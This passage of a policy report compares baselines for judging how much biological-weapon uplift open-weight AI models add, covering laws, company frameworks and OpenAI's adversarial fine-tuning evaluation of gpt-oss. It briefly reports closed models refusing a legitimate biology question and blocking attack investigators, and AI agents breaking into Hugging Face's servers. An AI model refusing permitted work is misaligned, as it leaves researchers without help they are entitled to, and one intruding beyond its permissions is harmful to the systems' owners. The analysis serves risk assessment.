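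OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a model that reaches High only after safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An open-weight model would have to meet the same standard without any monitoring of its users. When OpenAI considered publishing gpt-oss, it also compared the model with other open-weight models, which are a much later baseline than the tools of 2021.

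OpenAI also has to satisfy the state and European rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California law and a public summary of the framework it maintains under the European code.

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known types and CB-2 for novel ones. The thresholds also cover different people. In the April 2026 version, which Zhang quotes, CB-1 concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, while CB-2 concerns stronger groups, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". An expert who wants help with a known weapon does not fit neatly under either threshold as described.

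Anthropic has had trouble telling whether its models are below the higher threshold. Zhang reports that in February 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

Google calls its biological threshold "CBRN Uplift Level 1". Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Google's framework of September 2025 focuses on "low to medium resourced actors". Google argues that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to have the skill of a cybercrime syndicate in stealing it. This argument supports moderate security for weights on Google's servers, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download them.

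Meta's April 2026 framework covers a wider range of people, from small cells with low or moderate skills to groups with extensive resources. Meta says it aims to model adversaries whose abilities "reflect the specific deployment context". To apply this principle to an open-weight release, Meta would have to consider the whole range at once, because anyone could download the model.

The companies that publish many of the strongest open weights have said much less. Zhang found twelve developers with published safety policies as of 21 April 2026. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek were not among them, and none of the three appears to have published a biological release threshold since. Z.ai and Concordia AI acknowledge in their joint framework that such thresholds are missing. Outsiders therefore have no company threshold against which to check many of the disputed release decisions.

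| Rule | Baseline | Person helped | Limit | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Public information from sources other than foundation models | Not specified | Expert-level help with a weapon that could cause mass harm | No ban; in California and New York, publishing weights counts as deployment |
| EU code, acceptance of risk | Left to the company | Left to the company | The company's own risk tiers, with a safety margin | The company must assess versions without safeguards |
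| EU code, protection against theft | At least one more capable downloadable model | Not applicable | Any lower level of capability | Each stronger open release may exempt more models |
| OpenAI's High level | Tools available in 2021 | Novices with a basic technical background | "Meaningful" help | Safeguards must be sufficient before release |

### Where the limits have numbers

These rules contain many numbers, but few of them limit uplift. California's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion define how severe an incident would have to be, but they don't limit how much a model may increase its likelihood. The European code lets companies express risk as a probability multiplied by a cost in euros, but it also accepts labels such as "moderate". Zhang cites several researchers who have criticised AI companies for not setting explicit numerical risk tolerances.

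According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the definition of OpenAI's High level does not say whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, the first reading would require one success and the second 10,000. The word "meaningful" in the definition does not settle which reading is right, so two evaluators could agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether it is High.

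Anthropic came closer to a numerical limit in its 2025 system cards, which judged some biological trials by the ratio between people who had a model and people who did not. The formula for expected harm from Anterola and colleagues shows what a ratio limit assumes. Write B for the yearly harm expected with the baseline alone, which is N × p0 × h, and T for the additional yearly harm that a developer will tolerate. If the model changes only the chance of success, the added harm stays within T as long as

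p1 / p0 ≤ 1 + T / B

Suppose public sources alone lead to an expected 2 deaths a year and the developer will tolerate 4 more. The highest acceptable ratio of expected deaths with the model to expected deaths without it is then 1 + 4/2, or 3. If public sources improve until they alone lead to an expected 4 deaths a year, the highest acceptable ratio falls to 2. A developer that kept the old limit of 3 would accept 8 additional deaths a year.

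A developer therefore can't reuse a 2025 ratio limit in 2026 without first checking whether B has changed. Better public sources, more people attempting attacks or better defences could change B. The developer would also need evidence that the ratio in the trial resembled the ratio in real attacks.

Limits on the difference avoid part of this problem because they don't have to change with p0. But a trial can only measure the increase from a starting point, which depends on the year.

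### The date of the baseline

Researchers can no longer safely assume, as they could a few years ago, that a comparison group given a search engine instead of a model has no help from AI. Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above their links, and some of the linked pages are AI-written too. A comparison group with "ordinary internet access" may therefore effectively have a language model. If so, a trial will understate how much a new model adds to books, papers and conventional search.

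Developers can freeze the baseline at a past date, as OpenAI does, or update it to reflect what is currently available. The choice can determine whether a model passes. In the hypothetical example below, a novice has a 16% chance of completing a harmful task with a new model.

| What the novice has without the new model | p0 | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources of 2021 | 5% | 11 points |
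| Public sources of 2026, with all AI-written material removed | 7% | 9 points |
| Public sources of 2026, including AI-written search answers | 10% | 6 points |
| The same, plus models that anyone can download | 14% | 2 points |

A limit of 10 points would block the model only under the 2021 baseline. A limit of 8 points would also block it under the 2026 baseline without AI, but not if the search engine wrote answers. The last row uses existing models as the baseline and shows how far AI-written search answers can move a public-sources baseline toward it, even if nobody changes the rule.

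A frozen baseline prevents this drift by giving every generation of models the same starting point, so developers cannot raise the acceptable level of danger by filling the internet with AI. It works much like a fixed limit. With p0 frozen at 5% and a limit of 10 percentage points, a model fails whenever it raises the novice's chance above 15%, in 2026 or 2036. OpenAI words its High level as a measure of uplift, but while the 2021 baseline stands, the level effectively limits what a model can enable a novice to do.

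The drawback of OpenAI's 2021 baseline is that people in 2026 have newer tools. If a 2024 paper made a task easier and a model repeats its advice, a comparison with 2021 counts the improvement as the model's, even though a library could provide the same advice. California's public-information clause might exclude that answer, so OpenAI could have to treat a model as High partly because of information that state law disregards. State law would still require OpenAI to follow its own framework.

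A frozen baseline is also hard to test. Researchers can block chatbots and hide AI-written search answers, but they can't easily remove AI-written pages from the web or make volunteers forget what they have learned from AI. Limiting a search to pages from before 2022 helps, although website owners may have edited old pages since. Researchers could reuse results from older comparison groups, but those groups may have had different training or attempted different tasks. A 2021 baseline will usually be an expert's estimate of what a novice could have done then.

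A moving baseline is easier to test because researchers can observe what people currently use. It also comes closer to measuring what a release would add. But if the baseline includes AI-written sources, each new model can raise p0 for the next. A developer may then release a model it would have rejected two years earlier, even though its tolerance for added risk has not changed.

California's clause falls between the two. It refers to what "is" publicly accessible, so a paper published tomorrow can count, but an answer from a chatbot cannot. This seems the best of the statutory wordings for a public-sources baseline, because it allows for progress in ordinary science without letting developers justify one AI model's answers by pointing to another's. Its weakness is that someone has to establish where information came from. An AI-written answer at the top of a search page clearly comes from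 a foundation model, but a website that copies the answer is harder to classify, as is a textbook whose author used a chatbot for the first draft.

Regulators could instead update the baseline at set intervals, using a list of sources they had checked for AI-written material. From 2027, California will review some of its definitions every year, including what counts as a frontier model, but it is not required to review the public-information clause.

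## The case for measuring against public sources

Supporters argued for a public-sources baseline before California, New York or Illinois wrote it into law. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, invited comments for a report on open-weight models. The code-hosting company GitHub told the agency to judge such models against closed AI systems and "the availability of potentially dangerous information in books and via internet search". On that comparison, GitHub saw no evidence to justify government restrictions. Meta and several civil society groups asked for similar comparisons, according to the finished report's *Background* chapter.

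In its strongest form, the position is that governments and developers should restrict a model's release only for the harm it enables beyond what people can already do with search engines, papers and textbooks. Supporters can accept that attackers will sometimes learn something useful from a model. Attackers can learn from a virology textbook too, but libraries lend it out because nearly all its readers are students and doctors, and the few who aren't could easily find the same information elsewhere.

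### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

The most careful method for making the comparison comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors are mostly academics, but some work for Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or host open-weight models. They ask anyone who claims that open-weight models make some kind of misuse more dangerous to work through six steps:

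1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the misuse.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, which for biology include controls on materials and on DNA synthesis.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk, taking the existing risk and defences into account.
5. Consider how easily people could strengthen the defences, perhaps with the help of the same models.
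6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of different misuses and found that six were incomplete. The biological study was a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues, who warned that future open-weight models might let people without training obtain and make pandemic pathogens. Gopal and colleagues identified the threat clearly and covered some of the existing defences, but they didn't describe what such people could do without a model, compare the model's help with information on the internet, or spell out their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues conclude only that the paper could not by itself establish an increase in risk, not that its warning was wrong.

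*Propaganda or Science* makes a blunter version of the complaint. It reviews every source on biological risk cited in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-weight models. It found that the best evidence came from statements by Anthropic, based on data that outsiders could not see, and that the rest depended on a single experiment without a control group.

A control group matters because people can already learn a lot without a model. Suppose that 6 of 20 students complete a written planning task with a chatbot. If 5 of 20 similar students would have completed it with a search engine, the chatbot added one success, and if none would have, it added six. A researcher who tests only the chatbot group cannot tell these cases apart, and could use the same method to conclude that a university library is dangerous.

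The method can show that a technology adds considerable risk. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from the use of open-weight models to make fake sexual images of real people, because the models made such images much easier for non-experts to produce. They judged the marginal risk low for models that search software for security flaws, since attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the models too.

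They also say their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It has no way to weigh added risks against added benefits or to measure what the public loses when a developer withholds a model, and it cannot cover risks nobody has thought of. A developer who completed all six steps would have an estimate of marginal risk but no threshold for release.

### Monitoring instead of restriction

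NTIA also based its report on marginal risk. It counted a risk from an open-weight model only if that risk was greater than the risk from comparable closed models, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and additional to the risk from open-weight models already in circulation.

These conditions are more permissive than a public-sources baseline. In the earlier example of 100 people, the new model produces 5 more successes than public sources alone, but NTIA's conditions would count only the 1 it adds over existing open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues likewise allow comparisons with closed models or other reference points. The purest public-sources baseline comes from California's statute, which excludes foundation models from the comparison, rather than from those who argued for marginal risk. NTIA did warn that the existence of other unsafe systems does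 not make it wise to distribute an equally unsafe open-weight model.

In 2024, NTIA concluded that no current model, open or closed, offered biological uplift over information on the internet. In its *Public Safety* chapter, it said this might change if models became much better at multi-step reasoning, or if developers trained them on confidential or specially selected data. In its summary of 30 July, NTIA therefore recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict those then available.

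NTIA's *Recommendations* ask officials to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. That could include banning the publication of some weights. NTIA said the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions but did not rule out a future need for them, so the report is not a general defence of open release.

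The finding on biology is also out of date. NTIA's conclusion described the models of 2024, and the same comparison could give a different answer for those of 2026. In June 2026 the chief executives of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, asked Congress for more safeguards, warning that AI was making biological weapons too easy to design and create (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). A supporter of the public-sources baseline would still ask for a measurement, since the executives' warning does not provide one.

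### What restriction would cost

Restricting a model that adds no risk has drawbacks and no benefit. Supporters of open weights set out many of these drawbacks in a public letter of 24 July 2026. The letter had 25 signatories when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it that day (Lichtenberg, 2026). By 3 August it had more than 270, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the text.

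The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without paying to train their own, and let customers keep control of their data. They also expect more competition to lower prices. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sees one entity having too much control as AI's biggest risk. Open-weight models help many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services, which gives them a commercial interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't mean the drawbacks of restricting open weights aren't real.

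Biologists already face one of these drawbacks when closed models refuse ordinary questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, describes a test that cost $4.59. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models to explain a method for removing human cells and DNA from patients' samples, which makes the microbes easier to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick graded their reports between 60% and 85%. The older Claude Opus 5 also answered and scored 75%. DeepSeek's model produced one of the two best reports for five cents.

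Constantinides and Quick tested only one question, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers, so nobody can infer from their test how often closed models refuse legitimate work. Anthropic could also fix an oversensitive filter without anybody publishing weights. The refusal becomes a reason against restricting open-weight models when researchers have no comparable model to use, but Constantinides and Quick had four such models in September 2026.

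Defenders against computer attacks have run into the same problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyze the attack with closed models, but the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. The investigators used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News. The signatories argue more generally that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also say that outside researchers can examine open-weight models and develop better safeguards for them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that "the opposite" seemed to him at least as likely.

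The argument about defence is weaker for biology. A company can often repair a software flaw within days of finding it, whereas a team that designs a vaccine still has to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Open-weight models may help with the design, but an attacker does not have to wait for those later steps.

The letter does not mention biology or a comparison with search. Its signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which could be a much more permissive standard than marginal risk, because a demonstrated harm, on the most natural reading, has already happened, while a controlled trial can find uplift before anybody is hurt. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a reason to wait for harm anyway. AI would make biological attacks twice as effective before making them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted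 attack would probably be small, and governments would respond to it. The essay concedes that such attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no small attack before AI can enable a much larger one. Even if there is, weights that could enable a larger attack may already be in circulation by then.

### Whether information is the main obstacle

A last reason for the public-sources baseline is that lack of knowledge may not be what stops most would-be attackers. NTIA pointed out that physically producing a pathogen or toxin takes equipment and practical skill, and that design information may not be the highest barrier. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) holds that even non-experts can already cause biological harm without AI. It recommends safeguards at several points, including monitoring certain materials and screening DNA orders. Safeguards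 on materials that stop attackers who use textbooks may also stop those who use chatbots.

History gives this argument some support. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctoral graduates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet its deadliest biological attack in modern times is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon.

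But the record mostly shows that few people with the skills have the intention. It provides little evidence about people who have the intention but lack the skills, who are the ones a model could help. The laboratory argument also rests on the assumption that a model can't help once laboratory work begins. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment from a description or a photograph supplies some of the practical skill that its user was supposed to lack.

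### Public is not the same as usable

Critics object that a public fact may be useless to the person who needs it. It may be a single sentence in one of a thousand papers, written in terms a beginner doesn't understand, and another paper may contradict it. A model can help with all of these problems. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that analysts worry chatbots help people planning attacks combine public information into a coherent plan and check whether it is feasible, making them more confident about the procedure.

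An invented calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a beginner has to do five things with public information: find the right sources, understand them, reject the unreliable ones, combine the rest and correct errors in the resulting plan. With a search engine, the beginner has a 50% chance of doing each one properly, and with a model the chance is 80%. If the five chances are independent, the chance of a sound plan is

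- 0.5⁵, or about 3%, with search
- 0.8⁵, or about 33%, with the model.

The model has raised a beginner's chance of producing a sound plan about tenfold without revealing any unpublished facts. The laboratory barrier reduces the difference but not the ratio. If only 2% of beginners with a sound plan could carry it out, overall success would rise from about 0.06% to 0.66%. That is about 6 more successes per 1,000 attempts, compared with nearly 300 more sound plans. Even 6 could be far too many if each one might start an epidemic.

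Supporters of the baseline can reply that a trial with a search-only group measures this gain. Both groups have access to the same public facts, so any reliable difference between them comes from what the model does with those facts or adds to them.

The reply works for only one version of the rule. A developer could apply the baseline to content, by checking whether each answer is already published, or to outcomes, by checking whether people succeed more often with the model. Some of the supporters' examples suggest a content rule. Kapoor and colleagues say that an open-weight model merely duplicates existing risk if it provides biological information available on Wikipedia. The model in the calculation above would pass a content rule but fail an outcome rule with any strict limit on uplift.

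Kapoor and colleagues counted the ease of making fake sexual images with AI models as marginal risk, even though people could already make them with Photoshop. This suggests that they judge marginal risk by outcomes. To be consistent, they would have to treat a model that makes published biology much easier to use in the same way. The outcome rule is therefore the better statement of the position, and the only one that withstands the objection.

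Someone still has to run the trial early enough to affect the decision. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA called measuring marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" and acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a model's release. Its partial solution was to test the leading closed models first, since open-weight models would probably reach the same abilities later, and it called the interval the "policymaking runway". If a trial found large uplift from a closed model, officials would have to decide what to do before open-weight models caught up, which would leave them little time if the lag were 6 to 12 months.

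### What the rule would permit and forbid

Under an outcome rule, a developer could publish a model that scores well on biology exams, answers detailed questions about dangerous organisms and has no working refusals, as long as it helps attackers little more than public sources do. Supporters of the rule want this because such knowledge also makes a model useful in medicine. The table applies the rule to hypothetical models, assuming a regulator has already set a limit on acceptable uplift.

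| Model | Result under the public-sources baseline |
|---|---|
| It explains textbook biology, and beginners do no better with it than with search | The developer may publish |
| It reveals nothing unpublished, but beginners succeed far more often with it than with search | The developer may not publish |
| It gives the same large uplift, and people can already download an equally helpful model | The developer may not publish, although an existing-models baseline would allow it |
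| It can guide a beginner through a dangerous task, but search now does so almost as well | The developer may publish, although a fixed limit could forbid it |
| It designs harmful biological agents that appear in no publication, and trained users succeed far more often with it | The developer may not publish |

The last row covers biological design tools, models that work with proteins or DNA instead of ordinary language. NTIA noted that these could create new information, whereas language models mostly pass on what is already available. Many are much smaller than the models in its report. A public-sources baseline can cover them, but a trial with beginners might miss the danger because a design tool may be useful only to someone with training.

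The rule doesn't determine whether to release a model that nobody has compared with internet search. Kapoor and colleagues would have policymakers consider further intervention only after research has reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant marginal risk, which in practice allows an untested model to be released. A regulator could use the same baseline but require the developer to show before release that uplift is small. The argument for measuring against public sources is not a reason to prefer either approach.

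## The case for measuring against models already released

In 2026 a would-be attacker can download an AI model almost as easily as search the web. Supporters of the existing-models baseline therefore count downloadable models as part of what an attacker already has, and ask what one more release would add. If a new model is no more helpful than one already available, withholding it prevents little, because the attacker will use the other one.

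Some companies reason this way about closed models too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's framework formally allows "marginal risk increases relative to competitors to justify deployment decisions", and gives the company a lower score for it. The best-documented use of the baseline is OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave more weight than before to what the model would add to existing technology, because the company could do so little after an open release.

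### What OpenAI asked about gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It tested the larger one and found that, as released, it fell short of the company's High level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) then poses two more questions:

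- Could an attacker train gpt-oss-120b until it reached High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
- Would publishing it significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

Existing models are the baseline only for the question about advancing open models. OpenAI defines its High level by comparison with the tools of 2021, so how close a model is to that level does not depend on what rival companies have released.

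To answer both questions, OpenAI ran a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which a developer trains a private copy of its own model to be as capable of harm as possible, then measures that copy's capabilities. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one copy for biology, giving it a web browser, and another for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release either copy, and the researchers described their methods only in general terms to avoid instructing attackers.

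The test gives a developer an estimate of how capable its model could become if skilled people modified it, but more research is needed to determine how close such tests come to the true maximum.

### The comparison models and the scores

OpenAI compared the biology copy with a version of o3 without refusals. It had judged o3, its own closed model, to be below High. It also compared the copy with rival open-weight models, starting with DeepSeek R1-0528 and adding Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when their developers released them during the work.

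The table combines four of the biology tests from the model card and the paper. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, so their scores differ slightly from those in the model card.

| Test | What it measures | Human experts | The specially trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk questions | Accuracy of written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, with no clear difference from the three open-weight rivals |
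| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two expert scores and about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% by consensus, 42% for the median expert | Below both expert scores and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
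| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in 52 laboratory procedures that are not available online | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts but clearly ahead of all three rivals |

The copy scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge test and lower on the other three tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the copy had not reached High.

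That conclusion relied heavily on ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting. According to METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. If OpenAI had left ProtocolQA out, as one outside reviewer recommended, it would have had much less reason to call o3 safely below High, or to treat a model that resembled o3 as safe to publish.

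Two other companies raised the baseline while OpenAI was still evaluating whether its model would advance open models. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, gave the copy four further tests. On average, the copy did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, so OpenAI compared them with the copy itself. It found them competitive and concluded that no open model consistently beat the others in biology.

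The comparison was also biased toward making gpt-oss look more dangerous than its rivals. OpenAI gave its copy extra biology training and a browser, while most of its tests of the open-weight rivals used neither. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. Another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the ordinary version of gpt-oss, without a browser, on most tests. The bias strengthens OpenAI's case for release, since equal testing would probably have narrowed any lead gpt-oss had. But it also means that OpenAI never measured the existing models at their most dangerous, and so learned less about the risk they already posed.

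Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. On TroubleshootingBench, both the ordinary version and the copy beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin, so gpt-oss did add some capability. OpenAI gave no figure for how large an advance would have counted as substantial.

### What the outside reviewers could check

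OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods and results. It later explained that it chose a review because repeating the training would have taken too many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Among other changes, it added training on finding errors in laboratory procedures, introduced TroubleshootingBench and updated an old virology test.

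METR made 17 of the recommendations, classed six of them as highly urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six. OpenAI had restricted the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

The sixth was a request for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Reviewers could therefore judge how well OpenAI had trained and tested the copy, but not how far it was from the High threshold. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account.

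The comparison with existing models was only part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. If the copy had reached High, OpenAI's framework would by default have required further safeguards. The framework lets OpenAI adjust that requirement, under certain conditions, when another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did not need this exception because it had already placed gpt-oss below High. The decision therefore does little to support the argument that a developer may release a High model because others are just as dangerous.

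### Later uses of the comparison

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026 turns comparison with other models into a general procedure. Tse and colleagues hold that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. They scale the scrutiny of a release to its position against the best closed models:

- A release that exceeds them calls for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards.
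- A release that equals them calls for standard tests and shared safety guidance.
- A release well below them needs only lighter measures, such as simplified tests.

Allowing simplified tests for models well below the closed frontier directs most of the effort to the most capable models, but the closed frontier is a poor measure of what an attacker can download. Suppose that the best closed model scores 100 on some measure of dangerous capability, the best downloadable model scores 50, and a developer wants to publish one that scores 70. The new model might qualify for simplified tests because it is well below the closed frontier, yet it would score 40% higher than anything an attacker could already run without supervision. If the best closed model later scores 200, a release that scores 140 might also qualify, although it would exceed every model that existed at the start.

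Tse and colleagues limit this effect elsewhere in their framework. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones and would suspend any release in the red zone, where a model has crossed a limit set for its type of danger. In the yellow zone, developers can use partial releases, such as access for vetted researchers. Z.AI similarly let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

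Staged release can make a test against existing models easier to pass, though. The longer a developer waits, the more models its rivals are likely to publish, and the less its own model will seem to add. Kimi K2 was one of the strongest comparisons available to OpenAI in 2025. A year later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which gave any developer applying the same test afterwards a newer and generally more capable model to measure against. If other companies keep releasing stronger models, almost any model will eventually pass.

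Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, is a less clear example of the same reasoning. Meta released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and promised an open version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2 on tap*. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. That rating doesn't show how much risk Glimmer adds beyond other downloadable models. In an earlier safety report, Meta compared Muse Spark, a closed model, with both its own risk thresholds and "model families of comparable capabilities".

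### Equal to other models is not the same as safe

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, commented on the gpt-oss results when OpenAI published them. He agreed that they gave fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models at helping with biological harm. But this did not show that the risk was low, because the other models might be dangerous too. He thought the overall risk from models this capable was more relevant to avoiding a race to the bottom.

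Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect deserve the High label, and a 35% chance that o3 would. If o3 did deserve it, a score just below o3's would be poor evidence of safety. He also guessed that releasing gpt-oss would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, even after accounting for what other developers were doing. These are one person's rough estimates. He still tentatively supported the release because he expected it to prevent more deaths than it caused in the long run. That judgement depends on the release's benefits, which a comparison with other open models does not measure.

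### How small steps add up

An existing-models baseline rises whenever somebody publishes a more capable model. Write R₀ for the help that the best downloadable model gives an attacker at the start, and g for the increase that each new release may add. If every release uses its full allowance, the level after n releases is

Rₙ = R₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

If each release may raise the level by 10%, ten releases can raise it to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the starting level. The level more than doubles by the eighth release, even though every developer can truthfully report an increase of only 10%. The rule also sets no limit on how quickly this happens, so five companies that each release two models a year could complete all ten steps in one year.

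A limit in percentage points leads to steadier growth, but it also lets the chance of success keep rising until it reaches 100%. In an earlier example, a novice had a 14% chance of success with the models already available and 16% with a new one. Ten releases that each added two percentage points would raise the chance from 14% to 34%.

Developers might not notice these small increases. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their results are uncertain by several percentage points, which makes it hard to tell whether two models are equal. If a developer may publish whenever a test finds no statistically significant increase, a real gain of two or three points can easily go undetected. The next developer then starts from the higher level, so the permitted level can keep rising under a rule that was meant to allow no increase.

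*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a model with other available models can help show what a release adds. But it argues that a baseline of existing models could easily let total risk grow exponentially, and that developers should not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise undetected, and compares this to a boiling frog. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

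Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider a release's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, because a series of open-weight releases could raise the frontier to High or beyond without any single large jump. They also think even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. Once one such model is freely available, a developer who measures only against existing models can argue for releasing another.

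### One careless release

The level can also jump. Suppose the best downloadable model gives a novice a 15% chance of success, and careful developers limit each release to a 10% relative increase. Another company then publishes an untested model that gives the novice a 30% chance. That one release raises the level by more than seven permitted increases would, and every careful developer may now publish an equally dangerous model.

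If new models are measured against those already released, a careless company sets the standard for the rest, even if it never accepted the rule. A country or company that wanted looser standards could get them by releasing its model first.

Developers might raise their limits even before a competitor releases a model carelessly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) considers what would happen if companies' baselines also included the systems they expect competitors to build. Each company might then act recklessly partly because it assumed the others would. The paper also notes that it is unsettled whether a company's own earlier models belong in the baseline. If they do, a single company could repeatedly raise its limit on its own.

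### What withholding an equal model prevents

Supporters can reply to these objections that governments should have stopped the earlier, careless release, and that penalising later developers does nothing to correct it. If a careless company has already published a model that gives novices a 30% chance of success, an attacker can download it today. A careful company that withholds a model giving novices the same chance cannot bring that chance back to 15%, and it deprives researchers and businesses of whatever its model does better.

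The reply is strong when the two models are equal, but two models with the same average score may have different strengths. Suppose an existing model scores 80 on planning and 50 on troubleshooting, while a new one scores 60 and 70. Both average 65, but an attacker who downloads both can use the existing model for planning and the new one for troubleshooting, with scores of 80 and 70. OpenAI's results partly fit this pattern, since no open model led on every test but gpt-oss was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench. A developer should therefore compare its model with the best existing one on each task. Wallace and colleagues add that models with similar scores may differ in other ways that matter to an attacker, such as how easy they are to retrain and how often their answers contain invented facts.

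### Stopping the drift

Regulators could change the rule in two ways to keep small increases from adding up. They could cap the total increase from a chosen starting point, in addition to limiting each step. Or they could require developers to compare every new model with the same earlier model. In the table, the starting level is 100, the rule allows steps of 10%, and the total cap is 150.

| After this many releases | Compared with the latest model | Compared with the latest model, with a total cap | Compared with a frozen reference |
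|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 4 | 146 | 146 | 110 |
| 5 | 161 | 150 | 110 |
| 10 | 259 | 150 | 110 |

Under the cap, the fifth release can use only part of its allowance and later ones can add nothing. This favours companies that publish early, and somebody has to keep a running total across all developers. A frozen reference is simpler to apply because a developer only has to compare its model with the named one. The frozen reference resembles the European code's "safe reference model", though the code also requires that model's risks to be acceptable.

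Both changes weaken the original argument for the baseline. If a careless company publishes a model at 200, a frozen reference would still hold everyone else to 110, although attackers could already download something much more capable. A supporter of the existing-models baseline would object that holding the others to 110 then prevents almost nothing. It might still slow the next increase, because careful companies would not measure their own models against 200, but that benefit depends on how many companies obey.

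For gpt-oss, OpenAI combined a limit with a comparison to existing models, which handles this better than the comparison would alone. Below a fixed limit, the comparison can show that a release adds little and that withholding it would achieve little. Above the limit, the existence of other dangerous models is a reason to improve screening and other defences, but a much weaker reason to publish another.

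## The case for a fixed limit on capability

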